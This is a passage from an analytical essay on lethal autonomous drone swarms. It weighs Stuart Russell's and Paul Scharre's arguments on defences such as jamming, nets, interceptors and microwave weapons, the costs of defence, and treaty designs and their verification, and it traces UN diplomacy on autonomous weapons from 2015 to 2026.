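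Better evidence on several of these points probably exists already. Ukraine's military records should show how many drones its forces launched per hit, and whether that rate differed when software chose the target. Investigators who recover an intact drone could examine its software to see whether it searches for people or only for vehicles and buildings. Crew sizes for the release of ten drones in 2024, and for the launches that now send a thousand at a time, would show how close anyone is to launching a large attack with a few people. Both armies have good reasons to keep this information secret while the war continues.

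## Can large numbers of small drones be stopped?

Armies can now stop most of the drones that attack a well-defended area, but nobody has shown that any defence could stop tens of thousands of small autonomous drones arriving together. In December 2017 Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasures. He said the US Navy had a laser, but it took quite a while to bring down a single drone, and he doubted that it would work against a very large swarm. Defenders could use their own drones, but he thought they would need them "prepositioned pretty much everywhere that someone might attack". Later that month Scharre argued that countermeasures already existed and that chicken wire would stop the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

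Both men could be right, because a weapon that reliably destroys one drone may be of little use against 10,000. Some defences stop a share of the attackers, and others stop up to a fixed number. A jammer can affect every radio-controlled drone in its area, however many there are. A battery with 1,000 interceptor missiles can destroy at most 1,000 drones, so if the attacker sends 2,000, at least 1,000 get through. Russell's argument about scale is much stronger against defences that stop only a fixed number.

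### Spotting a small drone in time

Defenders first have to notice the attack. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study for the US Congress, says this is hard because small drones are quiet, fly low and sometimes hover, and sensors can misidentify them as birds or swaying trees. Radar can detect them about 6 miles away if nothing blocks the view, and cameras about 2 miles away in good light. A drone flying at 40 miles an hour covers 2 miles in three minutes. Other sensors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its operator, but they can't detect a drone that isn't transmitting.

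Even a detected drone may get through. In January 2024 an Iranian-made drone killed three American soldiers and injured 40 at a base in Jordan. According to The Washington Times (2025), US forces had detected it long before it struck but dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash".

### Jamming and the missing radio link

A jammer drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its operator, or sends false ones. The drone then typically hovers, flies home or goes to a preset place. Jamming fires no bullets over people's heads. It also works on many drones at once and uses no ammunition, so it is one of the few defences that can keep up as the number of attackers grows.

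Autonomous drones take away this advantage because they need no link to an operator. Jamming satellite navigation may still send some of them off course, but it can't stop their software from choosing a target. Autonomy therefore helps an attacker by removing the need for pilots and by disabling the defence that copes best with large numbers. Scharre included jamming in his lists of countermeasures, but Weaver, who had noted in 2017 that there would be no link to jam, was closer to the truth on this point.

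Figures from Ukraine's Kherson region suggest that defence against small drones depends heavily on jamming. Russia sent more than 5,600 drones there in the first week of June 2026, about three times the daily rate of a year earlier, according to Ukrinform's *Херсонщину за тиждень атакували понад 5,6 тисячі російських дронів*. The regional administration said that Ukrainian forces had "suppressed" 93% of them, a word Ukrainian officials often use for jamming. The remaining 7% is about 400 drones in a week. The article also says that 10% to 50% of the drones, depending on the area, were flying on fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't affect, so jamming alone can't explain the 93%. Either the defenders stopped many of the fibre-optic drones in some other way, or the figure is too high.

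Mukhina reports the governor's statement that drones struck the region up to 6,500 times a week, but that figure may count every drone launched. If defenders stopped 93% of those too, only about 455 a week got through. The rough ratio of one casualty for every 46 strikes would then become one for every three drones that arrived, though the casualty figure includes victims of artillery and bombs. On this reading, Kherson's drones hurt few people per launch largely because defenders stop so many, and a city without such defences could suffer far more casualties per launch.

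### Nets, guns and interceptor drones

A net works the same way whether a person or a computer is flying the drone. The Congressional Budget Office describes protective structures, often made of chain-link mesh, that cost less than $400,000 and are easy to assemble. They suit a hangar or bunker, but not a large area. Bad weather can damage them, and they may become less effective as drones become more precise and destructive.

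Ukraine has nevertheless used nets over large distances. *Die Drohnen-Fänger* (Hasselhoff, 2026) reports that they cover more and more of the country's cities and highways. Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire was therefore more serious than it sounded. But drones still kill people in Kherson despite its nets, and nobody has tested wire against the film's drones because nobody is known to have built them.

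Guns also work on autonomous drones, but such small targets are hard to hit, and bullets that miss can endanger people on the ground. Engineers are developing rounds that explode when they pass close to a drone, which would make aiming easier. *'This Is My Home'* (Kushnir, 2026) shows police units in Kherson trying to shoot drones down. A gunner can generally deal with only one drone at a time, so stopping a large attack would take many gunners.

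Interceptor drones fly into the attacking ones. They are less dangerous to people on the ground than missiles because they needn't carry explosives, though the wreckage and the attacker's bomb still fall to the ground. Ukraine began using them on a large scale in 2026, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to *A war of drones*. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of all long-range drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall.

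### How many get through in Ukraine

The best figures on interception are for these long-range drones, known as Shaheds after their Iranian design. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 launched that month, or 75%. Ukraine stopped 89% of the conventional drones but only 66% of the jet-powered ones.

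By the last week of November, Ukraine was stopping 77% of Russia's jet-powered drones and 91% of the others, some of which were decoys (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Russia launched more than 1,900 drones that week, and about 325 got past the defences (h.ua, 2026, *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада*). In early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate for jet-powered drones at 80% and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

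Scharre told Breaking Defense that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures. Ukraine's recovery supports his point, but it took months, and in October alone Ukraine failed to destroy more than 1,600 drones. A country in its fifth year of full-scale war, with very strong reasons to prepare, still fell behind when the attacker changed its drones. A city that had never faced a drone attack would not have that time to learn.

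These percentages come from one side in the war, and they don't transfer easily to small drones. A Shahed is large and may fly for hours over defended country, so defenders have time to track it by radar and intercept it. Drones released from a truck a few streets away would give them only minutes. Scharre also told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine mostly don't cooperate with one another, so stopping many of them doesn't prove that the same defences would stop a true swarm.

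Even a defence as good as Ukraine's might not prevent a massacre. If a city stopped 80% of the 125,000 drones that the film's $25 million might buy, 25,000 would get through. If one in ten of those killed someone, 2,500 people would die, close to the toll of the September 2001 attacks. Without the defence, 12,500 people would die.

### Lasers and microwaves

A high-energy laser destroys a drone by burning through part of it. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the laser has to stay on each target for tens of seconds before moving to the next. At 20 seconds each, one laser would need more than five hours to destroy 1,000 drones. Later lasers may be faster, but Russell's complaint in 2017 was fair. A missed shot could also blind someone or damage a satellite.

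High-power microwave weapons are a much better answer to this argument. They send a pulse of energy that disrupts or destroys a drone's electronics, whether or not the drone has a radio link. A single pulse can hit everything in its path at once.

In August 2025 the American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas microwave weapon at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. According to Epirus (2025), the weapon disabled all 61 drones it faced in five scenarios, including 49 with a single pulse. In one scenario an audience member chose which of two neighbouring drones to bring down, and Leonidas left the other unaffected. In another it made a drone fall inside a zone picked in advance, which would be useful near a crowd.

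Epirus, the manufacturer, held this demonstration for invited guests and acknowledged arranging it for easy viewing and within the site's safety restrictions. The company didn't announce how far away the drones were. Defence Industry Europe's *Epirus Leonidas destroys 49 drones in largest swarm test at Camp Atterbury* adds that it was unclear whether the 49 came as one formation or from several directions, which matters because a pulse stops only the drones it reaches. At 49 drones a pulse, the weapon would need about 200 well-aimed pulses to stop 10,000.

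Other tests had similar results. Ruitenberg (2025), in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*, reported that the British Army used a radio-wave weapon on several drones at once with almost immediate effect. Morales (2026), in *Defense firm's EMP 'Dragon' weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*, reported that the Turkish company Aselsan's weapon, Ejderha ("Dragon"), disabled 51 drones at once in November 2026. These drones were controlled through fibre-optic cables, so jamming radio signals would not have stopped them.

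Russell's statement that no effective countermeasures existed is therefore out of date for attacks with dozens of drones. Nobody has published a test against thousands. Armies also have few of these weapons. In July 2026 the Congressional Budget Office still described American lasers and microwaves as in development and not widely deployed. In October the Pentagon named four directed-energy weapons, a category that includes lasers and microwaves, for a programme to protect bases in the United States. They would be the first the programme fielded and tested at those bases, according to *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026).

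Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at Scharre's think tank, CNAS, doesn't expect microwaves to stop drones alone. She told Breaking Defense that other weapons should "thin the herd" as the drones approach, leaving microwaves as the last line of defence. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2025), a study she wrote with Molly Campbell found the United States unprepared for present and future drone threats. CNAS (2025) also warned that no air defence can give complete protection at all times. Scharre's colleagues were fairly worried about drones eight years after he told people not to fear slaughterbots, though their main concern was a war with China.

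### What it costs to stop a drone

American troops have sometimes fired interceptors costing millions of dollars at cheap drones, according to C-UAS Hub. At $1 million a shot, stopping the film's 125,000 drones would cost $125 billion, or 5,000 times what the attacker paid. No country could defend itself that way for long. The more immediate problem would be running out of missiles. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* gives the example of an army that makes 1,000 missiles a month, each with a 95% chance of destroying a drone, while its enemy launches 5,000 drones a month. The missiles would stop about 950 drones a month, or 19%.

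According to the same article, a growing number of Ukrainian interceptor drones cost no more than the drones they destroy, which greatly improves the defenders' odds. If an interceptor cost $200, Weaver's estimate for an attacking drone, and the defenders needed two for each attacking drone, they could stop all 125,000 for $50 million. This is twice what the attacker spent, but a rich country could easily afford it.

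Cheap interceptors solve the problem of cost per shot, but they would have to be in the right city. A government that wanted to protect 100 cities, without knowing which one the attacker would choose, would need 100 sets, costing $5 billion, and enough crews to launch them within minutes. Russell's remark about prepositioning has therefore held up better than his remark about countermeasures.

Microwave weapons could make each shot cheaper still, since a pulse uses electricity instead of a missile. Scoles (2026), in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, says that directed energy may offer a cheaper answer after decades of hype. But most of the expense is in buying the weapon, and one weapon can't stop an attack 20 miles away, even if it can fire thousands of cheap pulses.

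The Congressional Budget Office has estimated the cost of a layered defence for a military base 5 miles square, using four radars, 12 jamming systems, four sets of interceptors and 16 handheld jammers. The equipment would cost $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to maintain, and it might need replacing every four or five years. Adding soldiers to keep watch around the clock would cost another $6.6 million a year. Even this defence could fail against a large enough attack, and 28 of its 32 defensive systems are jammers, which can't stop a drone that has no radio link.

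$74 million would buy 370,000 drones at $200 each, so the attacker has a cost advantage. But comparing prices can mislead, because a defence is worth buying if what it protects is worth more than it costs. Spending a few hundred thousand dollars to stop one $200 drone is worthwhile if it saves a life. The price difference matters most when there are so many drones that the defender runs out of money or ammunition.

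### Cities, campuses and crowds

A city is harder to defend against drones than a military base, which has a fence, trained guards and often some empty land around it. In a city, buildings block radar, ordinary noise interferes with microphones, and bullets and broken drones would fall where people live. The Congressional Budget Office notes that bases in or near towns would also have to account for falling debris. Weaver saw this gap between military and civilian defenses in 2017, and most of the progress since then has been on the military side.

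Civilian protection has advanced furthest in Ukraine. Kherson has nets, police gunners and mobile concrete shelters on its streets. ABC News published a June 2026 agency photograph of one of the shelters. Ukrinform reported the same month that 30 companies had won the right to form private air-defence groups. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that he wasn't reassured by the suggestion that everyone might carry a personal defence against swarms, and nothing in Kherson suggests that such personal defences have become practical.

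In the United States, recent measures have concentrated on military sites. The Pentagon has expanded base commanders' authority to counter drones, according to a January 2026 headline in Small Wars Journal, and the four directed-energy weapons named in October are also for bases. Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) quotes Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, as saying after the company's demonstration that "stadiums and airports" would need such protection. Lowery has a commercial interest in saying so, because Epirus sells microwave weapons, but these places are probably easier to protect than a whole city. The organisers of a match know when and where the crowd will gather, and can set up equipment beforehand.

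A university campus, like those in the film, is harder to protect because students are there every day and move between many buildings. Locked doors and window screens would help against very small drones, and they don't depend on anyone spotting the attack. Scharre is right that such simple measures could save many lives. But people in Kherson accept nets over their roads because drones attack them every day, and a city at peace might not put up with such measures for years to guard against an attack that may never come.

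## What a treaty could prevent

Russell accepts that no treaty could stop people from building a few armed drones. He wants one that would stop factories from making them by the hundred thousand. He told Crowder that an attacker needs autonomy only to send tens of thousands of drones at once. Nobody can make that many in a garage, so a ban that prevented mass production would keep drones from being used as weapons of mass destruction, even if terrorists went on making some at home.

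Russell gives the same answer to Scharre's objection that the technology is already too widespread to stop. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, he and his colleagues polled people in the field and found a consensus that a graduate student could produce it. He doesn't think this makes a treaty pointless, because chemical weapons are easy to make too.

Russell is less convincing when he says that small groups have "no real reason" to make their drones autonomous. Ware (2019) points out in *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* that terrorists could release autonomous drones and leave, which would make them harder to trace or catch. Autonomous drones would also get past radio jammers. So some small attacks will probably be autonomous even with a treaty. This doesn't weaken Russell's main argument, because 30 drones can't kill 100,000 people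 whether or not they are autonomous.

### Finding a factory

Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that a ban would keep countries and companies from producing swarms openly, and that inspectors could look for secret mass production.

Open production matters because some companies already advertise autonomy. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021, Russell said that the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu promised "autonomous hit capabilities" and the ability to recognise and track people. He said customers could buy as many as they could afford. Under a ban, the manufacturer would have little reason to advertise such features, and the need for secrecy would make it hard to sell 100,000 of the weapons.

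Secret production is harder to stop, but a big programme is easier to find than a small one. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding any given workshop in a year, a terrorist group with one workshop will probably escape them for a decade. A government that spreads production over 40 workshops has only about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of keeping them all hidden for even one year, assuming the chances of discovery are independent. A single large factory would leave inspectors only one site to find, but it would be much harder to hide.

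Inspectors also wouldn't need to catch every small violation. A nuclear inspector has to worry about every bomb because a single hidden one can destroy a city, whereas fifty hidden drones would be a matter for the police. This makes Russell's treaty easier to verify than a nuclear one, provided that inspectors can recognise a banned drone.

### The chemical and biological weapons treaties

Russell's model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check that members comply. He told Crowder that anyone can find the recipes online, yet nobody mass-produces the weapons. "The whole point is you keep large quantities off the market", he said.

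If someone orders 500 tons of a chemical that could be turned into a weapon, the supplier has to find out who the customer is before shipping it. Russell wants drone companies to check their customers in the same way and report orders above a certain size. He also liked the idea of a kill switch, and of software that would keep a drone from working outside the country where its owner bought it. He admitted that people can defeat any computer security measure, but still thought these would be useful.

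The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections and puts no related duties on industry, which Russell considers a big weakness. In a 2017 chapter published by UNODA, Scharre noted reports that the Soviets had cheated on the convention partly because they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections can therefore help even when every government is obeying, because they give each one less reason to suspect the others.

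Scharre thinks the most important reason countries hold back from using chemical weapons is fear of retaliation. The major powers all had poison gas in the Second World War and didn't use it on each other's armies. But Japan used it in China, which had none, and Germany used it to murder people in the Holocaust. More recently, Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons on Syrian civilians. Russell's worst case is an attack on civilians, who can't retaliate, so fear of retaliation is least likely to prevent it.

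There is good reason for a treaty to ban production as well as use. According to Scharre, early treaties such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of a weapon, so armies could keep a stock ready, and the bans often collapsed during a war. A proposal summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) has the same weakness. It would ban the "human-independent use" of autonomous weapons and call for more transparency about what countries plan to deploy. A government could comply while stockpiling weapons that a later government, or the same one in a crisis, might use.

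### What armed groups have done so far

Ware reports that Islamic State carried out its first successful drone attack in combat in 2016, killing two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. The next year it announced a drone unit, the "Unmanned Aircraft of the Mujahedeen". In August 2018 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, survived an attempt to assassinate him with two exploding drones.

The 13-drone attack on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 was the largest of these attacks. Each drone carried small bombs and used satellite navigation to fly to a preset location, so it needed no pilot but did not choose its own target.

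None of these was a large autonomous attack, and no armed group is publicly known to have carried one out since. National armies carried out the reported killings by drones acting alone, near Chasiv Yar in 2024 and in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The attack closest to Russell's scenario of drones released deep inside an enemy's country was also by a state. Ukraine struck Russian airfields in June 2025, with human operators selecting the targets.

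This record fits Russell's view that small groups can carry out drone attacks without autonomy. It also fits Scharre's view that such groups are unlikely to cause mass destruction, since an attacker with 13 drones would need more than 700 times as many to send 10,000. But cheap attack drones became plentiful only in the last few years, so the absence of larger attacks before then is weak evidence about the next ten years.

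Ware expects terrorists to get autonomous weapons by developing them, by buying them or through leaks. A treaty would hinder buying the most, because if no company could legally sell the weapons, a group would need a smuggler or a friendly government. It would also leave fewer weapons to leak. It would do very little to stop a group with its own engineers from developing the weapons, but such a group would struggle to produce them in large numbers.

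Human Rights Watch (2020) argues from past treaties that the stigma created by a ban could also influence armed groups and countries that never signed it. Ware partly agrees, and suggests that stigma helps explain why terrorists rarely use chemical or biological weapons, though he calls norms "fragile and untrustworthy solutions". But terrorists may have avoided those weapons mainly because they are hard to make and handle, and some groups like being hated. Islamic State's newsletter celebrated a drone attack in 2017 as "a new source of horror for the apostates".

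### When the factories are already legal

When Russell proposed this system in 2017, a factory making a million small armed drones would have been very unusual, and good evidence that something was wrong. Ukraine and Russia now each make millions of first-person-view drones a year, which are legal weapons because a pilot chooses their targets. An inspector today would consider such a factory an ordinary military supplier and an order for 100,000 drones routine.

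Making these drones autonomous mostly requires software and a computer that can run it, and many attack drones already carry such a computer to guide them through the last seconds of flight. In CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), Scharre called it "a small technical step" to produce weapons that search for and select their own targets. If a government with five million piloted drones secretly converted 2% of them, it would have 100,000 autonomous drones without needing a secret factory.

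Scharre warned in his 2017 chapter that countries could not check a treaty from a distance if the only difference between a permitted drone and a banned one was its software. Countries can check some other treaties this way because satellites can see ships and missile silos. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, charities and campaign groups can monitor the ban on blinding lasers without inspectors, because the weapon is easy to define and its use is easy to prove afterwards. Autonomy is harder to monitor because it can be added to almost any weapon, and an army that used it would probably hide the fact.

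Russell's plan to ban the physical weapons and not the software is sensible if the weapons are physically distinctive. Its most serious problem is that the drones Ukraine and Russia have built since 2022 are legal as they stand and could become illegal with a software update.

A ban would still slow down a government that wanted to cheat this way, though a determined one could probably overcome the obstacles. Its army would have to test the converted drones and train soldiers to use them, and people involved in either step might talk. Doing everything in secret might also leave the army with a weapon it had never tried out in large numbers.

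Russell's idea of customer checks has held up much better as a measure against terrorists. A company can ask why a private customer wants 5,000 drones without knowing whether the buyer plans to add targeting software. Governments could require such checks now, for piloted drones too, without agreeing on a definition of autonomy. Ware points out that the existing international arrangements for controlling exports of advanced weapons technology are voluntary. Making customer checks compulsory might do more to keep large swarms away from small groups than a ban that didn't cover piloted drones. However, a buyer could still split an order for 5,000 drones into 100 orders of 50, so companies would have to share their records.

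### A full ban or a ban on weapons that target people

Campaigners have usually asked for a broad treaty, but one of them, Peter Asaro, said in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) that even a "full" ban would allow missile defences.

The best argument for a broad ban is that it would be simple. Scharre found that simple rules have the best record, because countries can only restrain each other if they know exactly what is forbidden. Russell thinks that moral simplicity has helped the chemical and biological treaties too. Soldiers may not use irritant gases in war, for example, even though many countries allow their own police to use them. This avoids disputes on the battlefield about which gases are harmless enough.

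A broad ban would be hard to achieve because armies would have to give up a lot. Scharre wrote that a ban's chances depend largely on whether a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Many of the weapons that countries have successfully banned had little military value. Autonomous submarines and anti-radar drones may have a great deal, and they don't pose the threat of a massacre in a city. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) argued that a treaty's effect would depend mainly on whether the United States negotiated it and persuaded other military powers to join. A ban signed only by countries without such weapons would do little to limit mass production.

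In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Frank Sauer holds that regulation is possible even though armies will find autonomy hard to give up. He argues that autonomy's strategic and ethical risks outweigh its military benefits, and he proposes a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This duty would help against Russell's swarms only if a person had to approve each target or small group of targets.

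In 2017, Russell suggested a partial ban that would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons but not autonomous submarines. He thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not, but that weaker steps, such as an informal moratorium or notifying other countries of new weapons, might allow more time to negotiate a treaty.

This kind of ban resembles the one on blinding lasers, which Scharre admired. That ban forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, rather than listing permitted wavelengths or power levels, so engineers can't get around it with a slightly different laser. A treaty could similarly forbid drones designed to select and attack people. The weakness is again software, because an army could legally buy a million autonomous drones that attack trucks and, in a crisis, load a program that makes them target the drivers instead. A ban on anti-personnel drones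 would therefore protect people less as the legal stock of anti-vehicle drones grew.

### The meeting at Max Tegmark's house and the St Petersburg idea

In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to see if they could agree on anything. The guests included AI researchers and people with military, arms-control and diplomatic experience. In his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalls that they seemed to be making no progress until they began to discuss compromises. One was to ban only autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload.

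In October 2019, experts on both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons together published a policy roadmap, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. It acknowledged that the weapons raised legal, moral and strategic problems, and also that AI might help armies obey the laws of war and harm fewer civilians. Each side had often stressed only one of these points.

The idea of a minimum size came from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. Russian diplomats realised that other countries would copy it and called a meeting, where countries agreed to ban exploding ammunition weighing less than 400 grams. Russell says the ban still holds, at least approximately. The size limit let armies keep their artillery shells while giving up a bullet that caused terrible wounds to a single soldier.

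A minimum size for autonomous weapons would let the major powers keep developing submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. It would also make a stockpile much harder to hide. If autonomous drones had to be about 50 centimetres across, a shipping container would hold roughly 2,700 of them instead of a million. Even if one in eight killed somebody, an attack from a single container would kill about 340 people. That would be a horrific terrorist attack, but far less deadly than a hydrogen bomb. To kill 100,000 people at the same rate, the attackers would need almost 300 containers.

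Russell doesn't suggest where to set the limit. If negotiators copied the 400-gram limit from 1868, they would ban the drones in *Slaughterbots* but not the Kargu-2, whose explosive alone weighs more than three times as much. Yet on the podcast Russell used the Kargu as his example of scalability, imagining someone who bought "a couple of hundred thousand" and wiped out a city. Armies would resist a limit high enough to ban the Kargu because it would affect weapons they already own. A lower limit would be easier to agree on because nobody is known to have the weapons it would ban.

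Russell himself has doubts about the limit. He thinks that manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would constantly push against it, and that a black market would probably appear. The history of poison gas suggests that he is right to worry about technicalities. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with gas but forgot about canisters. Germany released gas from canisters at Ypres in the First World War and cited the omission to justify it.

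The 1868 precedent may also make the proposal look more achievable than it is. Scharre lists exploding bullets among the banned weapons with limited military value, so armies lost little by giving them up. Tiny autonomous drones might be extremely useful in a city, where soldiers have to search one building after another. But inspectors can weigh a drone much more easily than they can check its software. They would still have to establish that a small armed drone was autonomous, unless governments banned all armed drones below the weight limit, including piloted ones. If the limit were low enough, that broader ban might be the easiest rule to enforce.

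### Robert Trager's case for nonproliferation first

Robert Trager, a political scientist who worked at UCLA and the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied to Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022. He wished Russell success but didn't expect the Geneva talks to produce an agreement in the foreseeable future. He recommended first trying to stop the most effective autonomous weapons from spreading, then working on rules for their use. If the weapons spread first, he argued, rivals will use them against each other and any norm against them will lose its force.

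Trager thinks major powers rarely give up an important military technology unless they have a substitute. He thinks they accepted the biological weapons ban because nuclear weapons did the same job better. This is a serious challenge to Russell, who treats Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons as evidence that the United States already accepts his argument. Trager expects autonomous weapons to do things no other weapon can, so he expects major powers to keep them, and smaller countries to do the same if they fear their rivals have them.

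He is also sceptical about inspections. Major powers have allowed only fairly unintrusive ones, he writes, and have relied on them only when missing a violation would not matter much. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, did little damage to the security of countries that had nuclear weapons. Russell's plan might pass this test for the United States, which could survive an enemy's hidden stock of 10,000 drones, but a small country with a hostile neighbour would have more to fear.

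Under Trager's plan, countries that gave up the weapons would need security guarantees, meaning promises by stronger countries to protect them. He bases the plan on the nuclear precedent, in which limits on who may have the bomb and a norm against using it have supported each other. Governments eventually negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, and he doubts that it would exist if the bomb had spread everywhere first.

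The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large, distinctive facilities, and drones require neither. This difference is also the strongest part of Russell's argument. Scharre said on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020 that more than 100 countries and some non-state groups already had military robots or drones of some kind. Nonproliferation could perhaps keep the best targeting software and the smallest specialised chips in a few hands for some years, but it could not stop Ukraine, Turkey or Iran from making autonomous weapons, because they already have drone industries.

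Trager's plan would also leave the largest stocks of these weapons with the governments most able to build them. The plan would reduce the danger from militias and rich individuals, but not the danger of a government using a swarm against its own people or a minority abroad. Russell's ban would cover both dangers if the major powers joined it. Trager admits that his approach "might not work", but the major powers would give up much less under it, since they would have to stop selling their best weapons but could keep them.

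## How governments responded, 2015 to 2026

About half the world's governments now support binding rules on autonomous weapons or are open to them. But official texts contain very little of Russell's argument about mass destruction, because the talks have mostly concerned whether machines can obey the law of war and how much control people should keep. A country's support for a treaty is therefore weak evidence that it accepts Russell's reason for wanting one.

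### Who welcomed Russell's talk in 2015

Russell aimed his Geneva talk at the self-interest of powerful countries, but he recalls in his Issues in Science and Technology essay that it made him "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, while the Americans and British were unhappy with him. He suspects that those two governments wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that might develop AI weapons.

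Cuba and Pakistan already supported a ban before Russell's talk, so it can't have persuaded them. Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, dates Pakistan's call for a ban to May 2013 and Cuba's to May 2014. Venezuela didn't call for one until December 2016. Ghana and Bolivia did so on 16 and 17 April 2015, within days of the talk, but they had heard many other speakers that week, and governments usually decide such positions at home.

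The enthusiasm of Cuba and Venezuela is also slightly odd, because poorer countries might be expected to want a weapon as cheap as the one Russell described. They may have expected the United States to have the best drones for a long time, or they may have enjoyed hearing a professor from California contradict the US delegation.

### The film and the Russian ambassador in 2017

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons nearly failed to meet in 2017. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) depends on its members' dues, and so many were unpaid that its president cancelled the August session. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. It paid later that year, and when the group met in November, Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the call for a ban, bringing the total to 22 countries.

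Russell showed *Slaughterbots* on the first day of that meeting. According to his essay, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him, "Why are we discussing science fiction?", and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. In an interview with Zeta Alpha, Russell gave the figure as 30 years. Both versions come from Russell, and Wareham, who also described the screening, doesn't mention the exchange. But other delegations expressed similar views in the official sessions. Israel referred to the weapons' "futuristic nature", and the United States and Britain thought it was "too early" to support a ban.

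These objections were about timing and did not address how many people a large swarm could kill. The Russian forecast also looks wrong now, since Russia reportedly used an autonomous drone in Zaporizhzhia less than nine years later. The ambassador could still be right about the palm-sized drones in the film.

Some delegations shared part of Russell's worry. After a panel on military effects, Uganda and Pakistan raised concerns about proliferation and an arms race, and Uganda endorsed a ban later that week. A month earlier, Pakistan had told the General Assembly that it wanted negotiations on several new dangers, listing autonomous weapons alongside chemical and biological terrorism. But Pakistan also called any weapon that leaves life-and-death decisions to machines "by nature unethical", an objection that doesn't depend on how many drones are used.

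The invited experts also had various reasons for supporting a ban. Sean Legassick of DeepMind said that people should keep control of weapons because war is unpredictable. Two speakers, whose views on enforcement were closer to Russell's, thought that inspectors could check a ban much as they check the ban on chemical weapons, with help from industry.

*Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) sorts the governments at the meeting into three groups. China, Russia and the United States rejected even a political code of conduct. France and Germany led a group of European countries that wanted a political agreement on human control. The Non-Aligned Movement, which included about 100 of the CCW's members, wanted a treaty. The governments agreed only to meet for another ten days in 2018. Russell told Crowder that this was "a small victory", since any country could have stopped the talks.

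### The principles of 2019 and the failure of 2021

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under several of them, the law of war applies and people remain responsible for what their weapons do. Under another, countries that develop or acquire such weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring them.

This was a weaker version of what Russell had told them. The same principle also covers physical security and protection against hackers, which seems to imply that a careful army could keep its drones secure. Russell doubts that it could.

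Another principle is that regulation should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. Russell had already told Crowder in 2017 that Russia was citing this concern as a reason to be wary of a treaty. He called the worry "kind of nonsense" because the ban on biological weapons had not stopped anyone from doing useful biology.

Supporters of a treaty hoped to start negotiations at the December 2021 review conference but failed. In his essay, Russell blames the United States and Russia, which he says "combined forces" to prevent any discussion of a binding instrument, with some support from Britain, Israel and Australia. The American government proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. The conference kept the GGE going, and the group met for two weeks the following year, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Its task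 was to work out "possible measures", which did not have to be rules.

Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a ban treaty by early 2022. Governments had known about the mass-destruction argument for almost seven years by then, but it had not persuaded the two whose support he most needed.

### The General Assembly votes

Russell predicted in the same essay that the diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a decision. He was partly right. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against that one.

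These majorities are much larger than the number of countries that want a treaty, because the resolutions asked for very little. The first told the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and the second arranged informal consultations in New York. The United States could vote for both while opposing binding rules. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third text, which anticipated negotiations, by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. This time the United States joined Russia in voting no.

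In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation, including to non-state actors. Russell had warned of all of these risks, but the resolution does not mention mass destruction or swarms. A government could agree to this wording whether it feared a militia with fifty drones or one with fifty thousand.

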